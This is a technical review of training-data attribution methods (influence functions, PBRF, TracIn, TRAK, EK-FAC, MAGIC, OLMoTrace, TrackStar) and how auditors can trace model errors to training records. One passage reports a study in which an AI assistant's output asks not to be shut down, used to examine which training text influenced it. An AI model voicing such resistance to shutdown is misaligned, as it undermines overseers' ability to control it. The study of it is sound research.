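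They then varied depth from 1 to 15 layers, each with 1,024 units, and found no strong relationship between depth and the size of any component. Their results for convolutional networks were consistent with this. On MNIST, the warm-start gap was 7.4 for LeNet, 13.4 for the eight-layer AlexNet, 7.4 for VGG13 and 4.4 for the 20-layer ResNet, the deepest of the four. Greater width reduced linearisation error, and more weight decay reduced every component.

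This result counts against Basu and colleagues' explanation that deeper networks have a much larger approximation error because of their curvature. If that were true, linearisation error should have grown with depth, but in these networks it was tiny throughout. The result doesn't flatly contradict their findings, because the depth test measured the size of each gap and not the correlation with retraining, and a gap can stay the same size while the ranking of the examples gets worse.

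### Which comparisons isolate depth

None of these experiments fully separates the effect of depth from other changes. In the first flower experiment, the deeper networks were also larger. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 table, the architecture changes from row to row. Epifano and colleagues kept the number of retrained weights fixed as depth changed, but only by leaving the deeper layers out of the retraining.

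In the depth test by Bae and colleagues, size also grows, from about 0.8 million weights with one hidden layer to 15.5 million with fifteen. Since the accuracy of the influence estimates barely changed as both depth and size increased, this null result is easier to trust than a positive one would be. Even their smallest network had over a hundred times as many weights as its 6,000 training images. The flower networks went from fewer weights than examples to more, which may be why depth seemed to matter in that study but not in the one by Bae and colleagues.

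A clean test would change the number of layers while keeping the number of weights constant, calculate influence for all the layers, and compare it with retraining averaged over many random starts. Recent controlled studies have varied other things or had other aims. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Better Hessians Matter*. They trained fully connected networks on 1,617 small images of digits and varied depth, width and training time, but they did this to vary the error in the Hessian. They mainly found that better approximations to the Hessian consistently give better influence scores. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without chosen kinds of text, which is a controlled test of the data. They used their larger architecture only with the larger training sets. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional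 M-estimation* (2026) derives precise theoretical results for deleting single records, but only for convex, single-layer models, and leaves neural networks to future work.

Hong and colleagues suggest one way that depth itself could matter. Popular methods for large networks save computation by treating each layer's curvature separately, which ignores how changing the weights in one layer alters the effect of changing those in another. The classical arguments for this shortcut concern networks with one hidden layer, and Hong and colleagues expected the ignored interactions to matter more in networks with more layers.

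The chain of weights from the previous section, θ = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_L, shows how bad this can get (again, this is an illustration and not a published result). With the full Hessian, the estimated fall in the slope from deleting the mistyped record is 45/196, or 0.230, at any depth. Now use only each layer's own curvature, 14gᵢ², where gᵢ is the rate at which the slope changes with weight i. Layer i contributes

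gᵢ × 1/(14gᵢ²) × (45/14)gᵢ = 45/196

to the estimated fall, and L layers contribute L times that. The estimate is 0.230 with one layer, 0.689 with three and 1.84 with eight, while the true fall is 0.643 every time. The three-layer estimate comes out nearly right, by accident. Every record's estimate grows by the same factor, so the ranking survives and a rank correlation would not reveal the problem. In a real network, the overlap between layers can differ from record to record, and then the ranking could suffer too.

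Depth can make an approximation to the influence function less accurate. On the flower data, Basu and colleagues could compare an approximate calculation with the exact one. The approximation was only slightly less accurate, though the loss was larger in deeper networks. Their approximation differs from the layer-by-layer one, but both become less accurate with depth.

### What the influence function predicts instead

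If the three gaps account for most of the mismatch, it is natural to ask what the influence function does predict. Bae and colleagues answer with the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. It is the set of weights θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θˢ)) − (1/n) ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes to the network's current predictions on the training data. The second rewards a higher loss on the record z, which has the effect of cancelling that record's contribution. The third is the charge for moving the weights. D is the Bregman divergence, a measure of the distance between a new prediction p and the current prediction q:

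D(p, q) = ℓ(p, yᵢ) − ℓ(q, yᵢ) − ∇ℓ(q, yᵢ)ᵀ(p − q)

With a squared loss, this is half the squared difference between p and q, and the label yᵢ cancels out. The PBRF measures how the network would change if it were trained to forget one record while keeping its other predictions, right or wrong, close to their current values. θˢ minimizes the PBRF's first term even if the original training run stopped early, so the non-convergence gap disappears by construction.

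The influence function matches this target far better than it matches retraining. The table shows rank correlations on a tenth of MNIST between influence estimates and the effect of a deletion, defined in three ways.

| Network | Retraining from the original random weights | Retraining from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
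| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions per network, unrelated rankings can easily produce a correlation of 0.4 in either direction, so none of the correlations in the first column can be distinguished from zero. Influence estimates failed to predict full retraining as completely in the network with two hidden layers as in the 20-layer ResNet, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are reliable in shallow networks. This result also conflicts with the finding by Basu and colleagues that the two kinds of retraining give similar results. They used training settings that tend to shrink the gaps, and Bae and colleagues object that people don't usually train networks that way.

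Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not fragile and accurately estimate a different quantity. Whether this should satisfy an auditor depends on which gap between estimate and retraining is at issue. They are surely right about the gap caused by non-convergence, since nobody investigating a record wants the effect of extra training mixed in. An auditor can remove that effect by continuing training once without the record and once with all the data as a control, then using the difference. In four networks with two hidden layers, this raised the rank correlation with influence estimates from 0.37 to 0.61, 0.57 to 0.75, −0.14 to 0.53 and 0.24 to 0.52, so a good part of the apparent failure in those networks came from omitting the control run.

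The warm-start gap is a more serious problem. Auditors who ask whether a model would have made the same error without a certain record usually mean a model that never saw the record, but the PBRF describes one that saw it and then adjusted. In the three-record regression, the two agree if training has finished, because the PBRF with λ = 0 gives a slope of exactly 1. If training instead starts from a slope of zero, takes very small steps and stops early at 1.2, the PBRF gives a slope of −0.24. Training without the bad record gives 0.37 if it runs for the same length of time, and 1 if it runs to the end. The disagreement is far larger here than it would be among thousands of records because one record dominates the example, but the direction of the problem is general.

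A single retraining run isn't what the auditor wants either, because its result depends on the random seed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment with a fully connected network trained on data about concrete. Deleting one record and retraining gave results so noisy that their correlation with the predicted effects was close to zero. A correlation appeared when the results were averaged over many seeds. The predictions came from a method that differentiates through the training run, so the experiment doesn't show that influence functions are accurate. But noise from retraining could partly explain the near-zero correlations with full retraining in the table.

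For most errors in a network of any size, influence scores are a reasonable way to list suspect records. Bae and colleagues show that the PBRF can pick out mislabelled examples, and for that purpose it hardly matters which deletion it describes. An auditor who wants to claim that a record caused the error needs to retrain several times with the record and several times without it, and check that the difference is larger than the variation between seeds. It probably won't be for a single record in a dataset the size of ImageNet, so it is sensible to test a group of suspect records together. The influence function is not much help in predicting the result of that test. Basu and colleagues found correlations of only 0.01 to 0.21 for groups in an 18-layer network on MNIST. Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error was negligible for single records but rose sharply when they deleted a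 tenth of the data or more.

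## Tracing through the whole training run: methods, accuracy and cost

The influence function uses only the finished weights. If training stopped before a minimum, or could have ended at a different one, an example's effect also depends on when training used it and on every later step. Several methods therefore trace the whole training run. The most exact can predict the effect of removing data far better than the influence estimates in the previous section, but so far only for fairly short runs, and for one run at a time.

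### Training as a chain of steps

Take the three records again, (1, 1), (2, 2) and the mistyped (3, 6), and the line y = θx. This time, train the slope by gradient descent with one record per step, and stop after a single pass. A step with the record (x, y) is

θ ← θ − ηx(θx − y)

Starting from θ = 0 with η = 0.1 and the records in that order, the slope goes to 0.1, then 0.46, then 1.846. Each step multiplies earlier contributions by 1 − ηx², which is 0.9 for (1, 1), 0.6 for (2, 2) and 0.1 for the mistyped record. The record (1, 1) moves the slope by 0.1, but the next two steps shrink this to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.006. The mistyped record comes last, so its contribution of 1.386 remains in full. If it comes first, it contributes 1.8, and the next two steps shrink this to 1.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.972. Skipping the mistyped record and rerunning the other steps changes the final slope by exactly these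 amounts, 1.386 when it comes last and 0.972 when it comes first.

A record's effect can therefore depend on its place in the training order, even in a model with no hidden layer. In this example, the order would hardly matter after many passes with a small step size, because the slope would end close to its least-squares value.

In a network with many weights, the multiplier for step t is a matrix, M_t = I − ηH_t, where H_t is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give this approximation for the rise in the final test loss if step s had left out example z:

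η ∇ℓ(z_test, θ_T)ᵀ M_{T−1} ⋯ M_{s+1} ∇ℓ(z, θ_s)

From right to left, the example's gradient gives the change to the weights at step s, the matrices carry that change through every later step, and the test gradient at the final weights θ_T converts it into a change in loss. Each H_t involves all the layers, so a ten-layer network trained for 30,000 steps makes a chain of about 300,000 layer computations. Doubling either the number of layers or the number of training steps doubles the length of the chain.

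### Methods that shorten or avoid the chain

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, leave out all the matrices. Their method, TracIn, credits an example with the fall in test loss during the steps that used it. With one example per step, these credits add up to the total fall in test loss over the run. In practice an auditor supplies a training example, a test case and some saved checkpoints. The software computes the gradient of the loss on each at every checkpoint k, and returns

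TracIn(z, z_test) = Σ η_k ∇ℓ(z, θ_k) · ∇ℓ(z_test, θ_k)

A positive score means that training on the example lowered the test loss, so the score has the opposite sign to the influence I defined earlier.

The three-record run shows the cost of ignoring later steps. Suppose the mistyped record comes first, and the test case has input 3 and correct answer 3. The record's step cuts the test loss from 4.50 to 2.88, so its exact credit is 1.62. Yet without that step the final loss would have been only 0.47 higher, because the later steps would have made up most of the difference. (The mistyped record counts as helpful here because the slope started far too low, and any upward push was an improvement.)

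TracIn does well at a less demanding task. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, trained a 56-layer ResNet on the result, and ranked the images by their influence on their own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and for one other method. All three methods were restricted to the last layer. The results depend on which checkpoints are used. TracIn found more mislabelled deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks with the 150th, probably because the network learns different classes at different times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability methods, also warns that relying on selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

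EK-FAC approximates the Hessian in the influence function so that it is practical to compute. For one example, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two much shorter lists, the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. In a language model, it is a sum of such products, one for each position in the text. EK-FAC approximates the layer's curvature with two small matrices, one describing how the inputs vary together and the other how the output gradients do. It then re-estimates the curvature along each of the directions given by these matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a Hessian with a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have two million between them. An auditor supplies the finished model and its training data and gets an influence score for each example. The method treats each layer separately, so it has the problem with interactions between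 layers described in the previous section. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion weights using four GPUs, but they measured only speed and memory at that size.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats a trained network as a logistic regression. For small changes to the finished weights, the output changes roughly linearly at rates given by its gradient, so the gradient can serve as the inputs to a linear model. The gradient has one entry for every weight in the network, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to get a much shorter list that roughly preserves the dot products between examples. It then computes scores with the logistic-regression deletion formula discussed earlier, averaging over a handful of trained models. Park and colleagues report that TRAK can match the accuracy of datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

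Datamodels don't use gradients. Researchers train many networks on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear regression that predicts the output on one test case from ones and zeros marking which examples were in each subset. The regression weight on an example is its score. In *Datamodels* (2022), predictions for new subsets of CIFAR-10 almost perfectly matched the average output of 100 networks trained on each subset. However, according to Park and colleagues, accurate scores may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs. Since the method uses only the networks' outputs, extra layers matter only by adding computation to each run or by making the outputs harder to predict with a linear model.

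### MAGIC, step by step

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the whole chain. It gives each training example a weight in the training loss, 1 if the example is in the data and 0 if it is not, and fixes everything else about training, including the random seed and the order of examples. The final test loss then depends only on these weights, and MAGIC calculates the derivative of that loss with respect to every weight in a single backward pass.

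The pass carries one list of numbers, Δ, which records how much the final test loss would change if the network's weights at a given point in training changed slightly. For plain gradient descent it works like this:

1. Set Δ_T to the gradient of the test loss at the final weights.
2. Go back one step, and load the weights θ_t from before that step and the batch it used.
3. For each example i in the batch, record the contribution −η ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ_t) · Δ_{t+1}.
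4. Carry Δ back through the step: Δ_t = (I − ηH_t)Δ_{t+1}.
5. Repeat from 2 until the start of training, then add up each example's contributions.

The predicted loss after removing a group of examples is the current loss minus the sum of their scores. For other optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into steps), the same recursion runs over both the weights and the optimiser's stored values.

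The three-record run, with the mistyped record last, is small enough to check by hand. With the final slope in place of the test loss, Δ starts at 1. The mistyped record contributes 1.386, and its step cuts Δ to 0.1. The record (2, 2) contributes 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.036 and cuts Δ to 0.06. The record (1, 1) contributes 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006. One pass therefore gives the same three figures as before. They exactly match the effects of removing each record because the loss is quadratic and training uses each record once. In a network, the contributions are exact derivatives, but removing a record is a finite step, so the straight-line error remains.

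Saving the weights from every training step would take far too much storage. MAGIC saves them at only a few steps and recomputes the rest as it works backward through training, so its memory use grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

### How well it predicts

Most recent work measures accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The tester draws random subsets of the training data, all the same size, trains a model on each and records its output on a test case. The attribution method predicts each output by summing its scores for the examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test cases. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough to measure it.

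Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by dropping a random 1% of the training data. Its LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. They also fine-tuned (further trained) the language model Gemma-2B on instructions and answers. MAGIC's LDS there was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by orders of magnitude.

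These numbers are much higher than the near-zero correlations in the previous section, but they come from a different test. One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, and the combined effect of 500 images is easier to measure than the effect of one. The groups are also random, whereas the examples an auditor suspects usually have something in common.

The first of MAGIC's three main limitations is that every test case needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For the ResNet-9, each pass takes about 15 minutes on one GPU. TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower, but their running time hardly rises with the number of test cases, while MAGIC's rises in proportion. Tracing one error in a model that took a month to train would take the equivalent of three to five months on the same hardware.

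Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the example weights changes the derivative only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training routines are not smooth. Researchers can often find a smooth variant, though it may take some work, or they can train for a few hundred steps first and trace only what follows. Neither option is ideal for an audit, because a modified routine produces a different model from the one that made the error, and tracing only the later steps leaves the earlier data untraced. In practice, a developer would have to choose a smooth routine before training.

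Finally, the predictions become less accurate as more data is removed, because they are linear approximations around the full dataset. The decline was visible by the time Ilyas and Engstrom had removed 20% of the data.

### What this model would have done, and what an average one would do

Because MAGIC follows one run with a fixed seed, it also answers a different question from most earlier methods. Let f(w) be the output after training with example weights w, and f̂(w) a prediction of it. Averaged over seeds, the squared error of the prediction splits into two parts:

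E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

Ilyas and Engstrom call the first term on the right the reducible error. A method that correctly predicts the average output reduces it to zero. The second term, the irreducible error, is the variation between runs, which no method that uses only the data can remove.

In the three-record run, the final slope is 1.846 if the mistyped record comes last and 1.432 if it comes first, with the other two records kept in the same order. If these are the only possible orders and are equally likely, the best prediction from the data alone is the average of the two slopes, 1.639, which is off by 0.207 in both cases. The irreducible error is therefore 0.207², or about 0.043. An auditor who also knows the order can predict the slope exactly.

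Fixing the seed and the order removes the irreducible error, and Ilyas and Engstrom call this task single-model attribution. It suits questions about a particular mistake, such as why this network labelled this patient "low risk". A hospital deciding whether to delete some records before training its next model needs to know the average effect across seeds instead. Averaging perfect single-model predictions over many seeds would predict that effect perfectly, but a method that predicts the average well may be quite wrong about any one model. The gap between 0.96 and 0.25 probably overstates how much worse the earlier methods are, because TRAK averages over several models and the test scored it on the behaviour of one.

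### Long runs, other optimisers and other seeds

Deng and colleagues sort the errors of methods that trace the whole training run into three kinds. *Config-level* errors arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one used. *Algorithm-level* errors come from approximations such as the straight-line estimate. *System-level* errors come from rounding and hardware, and also affect retraining. The taxonomy does not cover MAGIC, but they suggest extending it to MAGIC as future work.

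The biggest configuration error came from assuming the wrong optimiser. Most methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train large models with AdamW, which scales each weight's step using running averages of its past gradients and their squares. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW and checked both versions against training reruns that left one example out of one step. For GPT-2, a small language model, the correction raised the rank correlation with the reruns from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate (the step size η).

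After that correction, most of the remaining error depended on the learning rate and the number of training steps after the example. Even with the right optimiser, the correlation for a fully connected network on MNIST was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 but only 0.21 at 0.001. Each step adds error from the straight-line approximation, larger steps add more, and the errors accumulate until the end of training. Examples from late in training are therefore easier to trace than early ones. Deng and colleagues also found a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. On MNIST, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors, so an auditor could use it to decide which scores to distrust.

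Three other teams have tested MAGIC's predictions against retraining. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ten seeds and added a language model fine-tuned on short stories. Liu and colleagues removed single text sequences from a run of only 16 steps. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained language models with 86 million and 152 million weights from scratch on web text and arithmetic. They traced a complete run and short windows within runs.

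| Study | Model and training | Data removed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | random 1% | 0.96 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | random 1% | 0.91 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | random 5% | 0.78 |
| Chen and colleagues | 12-layer language model, fine-tuning | random 1% | 0.995 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2, 16 steps | one sequence | 0.83 |
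| Lee and colleagues | 86M language model, 25-step windows | random subsets | 0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues | 152M language model, 100-step windows | random subsets | 0.86–0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues | 86M language model, full run | random subsets | 0.17–0.22 |

The full run failed for a numerical reason first. Going backwards, Δ grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, and after 30,518 steps nearly 45% of the scores were no longer finite numbers. Growth of 0.4% compounds over that many steps to a factor of about 10⁵³, and the usual 32-bit number format stops near 10³⁸. Lee and colleagues then capped Δ to keep it finite, but the resulting scores were statistically indistinguishable from chance. (That test used only 12 subsets for each of two seeds, so it could easily have missed a modest correlation.)

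The 86M network has the same number of layers in every row, yet its correlation is 0.99 over 25 steps and about 0.2 over the full run. This is some of the clearest evidence so far that longer training can make a trace much less accurate even when depth stays the same. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the capping affected only the full run. When Lee and colleagues lengthened a window to 400 steps, the correlation fell to −0.08, but the batch size had changed too.

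They also tested whether a ranking from one run holds in another by scoring the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. The rank correlations between runs were between −0.01 and 0.09, so a block that was harmful in one run was about as likely as any other to be harmful in another. Patterns across whole categories did carry over. Worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts were two to three times as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. When the team continued training without any worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after deleting the same amount of random data. Part of this difference may be because the worked examples had the same format as the test problems. A developer who finds that a passage caused an error in one model may therefore learn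 almost nothing about the next model, while a claim about a type of data can hold for both.

### Tracing many errors at once

An auditor with 500 errors to explain would need 500 MAGIC passes. Chen and colleagues' method, SPELL, needs fewer. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can start from any weighted sum of test losses and return the same weighted sum of their scores. SPELL runs backward passes on a limited number of these sums, pairs each with a forward pass, and reconstructs the scores for each test case from the results.

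Using fewer passes greatly reduces accuracy. With 100 backward passes for 500 test cases and 1% of the data removed, SPELL's LDS was 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the stories, against 0.91 and 0.995 for one pass per case. The alternatives did worse at the same budget. But an auditor who suspects that a set of errors has a common cause can add up their losses and run one exact pass on the total. This identifies the examples responsible for the errors as a group, but not which example affected which error.

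### Confirming a suspect by retraining

Every score in this section is a prediction, which an auditor can check by removing the example and retraining. For one suspect example, this takes less compute than MAGIC, because retraining takes one training run and MAGIC's backward pass takes the equivalent of three to five. Attribution methods are worth using when the auditor needs a shortlist from thousands of possible suspects.

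To find out whether an example caused an error in a particular model, an auditor can:

1. Rerun the original training with the same seed, order and settings, and check that the error comes back. Any difference in the loss gives the size of the noise from hardware.
2. Rerun it with the suspect's weight set to zero wherever it appears. Deleting the record from the file instead could shift every later example into a different batch.
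3. Compare the loss on the error with that of the first rerun.
4. Repeat with randomly chosen examples in place of the suspect, to see how much removing anything at all would have changed.

The effect of one example can be so small that rounding errors can obscure it. Liu and colleagues ran their leave-one-out tests at higher numerical precision than is usual for language models and turned off dropout, which randomly disables units during training.

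Copies of a record can hide each other's effects, as the duplicated record did in the linear regression. The auditor should therefore search for near-copies and remove them together, and shouldn't rule out a record just because testing it alone showed no effect.

The auditor can start the rerun from the last checkpoint before training first used the suspect, provided that the checkpoint includes the optimiser's stored values, because the original run and the run without the suspect are identical until then. This saves most of the computation if training passed through the data only once and reached the suspect near the end. If training made many passes, the suspect probably appeared early, so the saving is small.

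A positive result shows that the example affected this model. A claim about other models trained on the same data still requires the comparison across several seeds described in the previous section.

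## Tracing a language model's errors to its training text

Large language models learn from billions of documents, and retraining one to test each suspect document takes far too much computation. An auditor tracing a wrong answer therefore usually has to work from a list of passages selected by some method. Some methods look for text that resembles the answer, while others estimate which text made the model more likely to give it. The resulting lists often overlap little, because a passage can repeat the answer word for word but have almost no effect on whether the model gives it.

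### Searching for the same words

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds every long run of tokens in a model's response that also appears in the model's training data. It works for OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. For the largest OLMo model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per response.

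The software is fast because it uses an index that lists every position in the training data, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the response, it looks up where the rest of the response would fall in that order. The longest match must be next to that point because the sorting puts texts with the same beginning together. The software finds the point by halving the list about 40 times. It repeats this for every starting position, then drops any match that is part of a longer one. It keeps the matches least likely to occur by chance, about 23 for a response of 450 tokens, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

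None of these steps uses the model's weights, so the number of layers doesn't affect the search, and the tool would return the same documents if a person had typed the response. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as the cause of the output or as evidence that it is true. In one of their examples, OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool finds the same phrase in the training data. The model may have learned the fact from the matching page, or it may have learned it from pages that word it differently, in which case deleting the matching page would change nothing.

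A failed search doesn't rule out the training data as the source of an error. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. It used mean reciprocal rank, which scores each search 1 if the first result is right, 1/2 if the second is, and so on, then averages the scores. For snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method, because every renamed variable breaks the match.

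Matches may also miss the part of a response that matters most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgments by the largest OLMo model. The model's intermediate reasoning contained 86% of the matched tokens, its explanation 12% and its decision about 1%. The decision's low share is expected, since a decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, but it leaves an auditor with very little text to trace.

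### Passages that state a fact and passages that change the answer

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared training passages that state a fact with passages that affect a model's answer about it. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on the 365 million passages of C4, a public collection of web text, and tested it on 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. For each fact, they ranked all the passages by several methods and used a separate model to check whether the top results state the fact. To measure whether a passage affects the answer, they trained the finished model for one more step on that passage alone and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

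Their own method, TrackStar, multiplies the gradient for a passage by the gradient for the answer, as TracIn does at each checkpoint, but corrects both gradients first. It divides each entry by its typical size during training, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, and reduces the directions that all questions of the same form share. It also scales every gradient to the same magnitude, because long, irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients. Without the last two corrections, the mean reciprocal rank drops from 0.338 to 0.003.

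| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko (compares meaning) | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 is much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages change the answer 2.5 times as much. Poor examples from BM25 don't explain the difference, because TrackStar's choices also had more effect than sentences labelled as stating the fact. In this second test, which used 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, one step of training on the labelled sentences raised the probability of the answer by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices.

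The one-step test favours TrackStar because, to first order, the effect of a gradient step is a product of two gradients, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. The test also measures how a passage would change the finished model, which may differ from how it changed the model during training. If the model learned a fact from a page early on, another step on that page may add nothing. Chang and colleagues used this test because retraining at that scale wasn't practical. It is good evidence that stating a fact is different from affecting the answer, but weaker evidence that TrackStar finds where the model learned the answer.

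The team also traced 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage that supported the answer, and many of those answers were acceptable. For example, the model gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as "actor", while the dataset's answer was "comedian". A much larger share of the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from partial information. It gave the language of "Présent" as English instead of French, and one of the top passages was a web page that repeats "Sorry, this entry is only available in English". If that page contributed to the error, an auditor searching for a false statement about "Présent" would not find it.

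### Influence in larger models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. Previous work had stopped at 300 million weights. For most of their analysis, they searched at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens each.

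In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of training sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. Still, each sequence had little influence on its own. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and a score of 0.1 means that adding another copy of the sequence would make the output about 11% more likely. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned typical responses from a great many sequences.

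Exact copies can have tiny scores too, so a low score doesn't mean that the copies were irrelevant. When the 52-billion-parameter model completed the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, the 100 most influential sequences all contained the sentence, but the top one scored only 0.009. The model had probably learned the sentence so well already that another copy would hardly change anything. Similarly, the duplicated record in the linear regression had a small effect because the other copy still pulled the line up.

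As the models got larger, the influential passages shared fewer words but more ideas with the output. In one test, the output was an AI assistant's request not to be shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared short phrases with this response but had little to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in the American colonies, where churches had got used to "existing" under their own authority. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. English passages had almost no influence on the smallest model's responses in other languages, but they had more influence on larger models' responses.

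This seems to conflict with Chang and colleagues' finding that influential passages were more likely to state the relevant fact as models grew and trained for longer. But in both studies, influence shifted from passages with shared words towards passages with shared meaning. For simple facts, the most influential sequences for all four of Grosse's models often contained the answer. Neither study isolates the effect of depth, because the larger models differed in more than their number of layers.

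BM25 seems especially unsuitable as a measure of influence because it ignores word order. A language model completes "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington" because of training passages that mention the office before the name. When Grosse and colleagues wrote passages with the order reversed, the influence fell almost to zero. BM25 would score both versions the same.

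They checked their estimates against the PBRF, which describes how a finished model adjusts to one example, rather than against retraining. They analysed the models before they were trained to be assistants, and set aside sequences as probably spurious if their influence came from only a few tokens. The results are best treated as a description of influence scores in large models, and they don't establish what any passage caused.

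### Which layers to use

To save computation, many earlier studies calculated influence only for a network's last layer. Grosse and colleagues found that influence in the 52-billion-parameter model was spread almost evenly over the lower, middle and upper layers on average, so this shortcut would miss most of it. The most influential passages also differed between layers. For the sentence "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the top passages for the lower and upper layers contained the name of the index, while the top passage for the middle layers discussed economic statistics in general without naming it. Influence for memorised quotations was mostly in the upper layers, while influence for arithmetic, programming and translation was mostly in the middle layers.

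These patterns may not show where the model stores information. As in the network with two multiplied weights, the split between layers can depend on how training happened to set the weights in each layer, even when the predictions are identical.

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) recommends the opposite end of the network. Its argument is that the effects of different examples cancel out more in the last layers than in the first. The first layer of a language model is normally a table with one list of weights, or embedding, for each token. An example only has a gradient for the tokens it contains, so the TracIn score reduces to a sum over the tokens that two texts share:

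score = Σ η ∇ℓ(z, e_w) · ∇ℓ(z_test, e_w), for each token w in both texts

Here e_w is the embedding of token w. The score takes little compute, and the gradients still carry some information about meaning because they pass through all the layers above. But two texts with no tokens in common get a score of zero, whatever their effect on each other, so the method would miss the cross-language influence that Grosse and colleagues saw in larger models.

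*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) disputes the recommendation, arguing that cancellation is an unreliable guide to which layer is best and that the middle attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, give better estimates. It also gets better results by taking a vote across layers or combining their rankings than by averaging their scores. Until researchers settle the question, an auditor who can use all the layers should do so, and should be suspicious of a result that appears in only one.

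### Tests of the scores, and how far methods agree

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and got poor results in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence functions, since a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. Bae and colleagues had measured versions of the first two problems in smaller networks.

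Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, looked for the causes by changing one property of the data at a time. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned each fact only from the documents about it, so they knew which documents an attribution method should find. For a fact with N documents, they counted how many of those documents the method ranked in its top N.

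With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the documents and EK-FAC found 70%. With fifty documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the test question reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout, largely because every invented function had a distinctive name.

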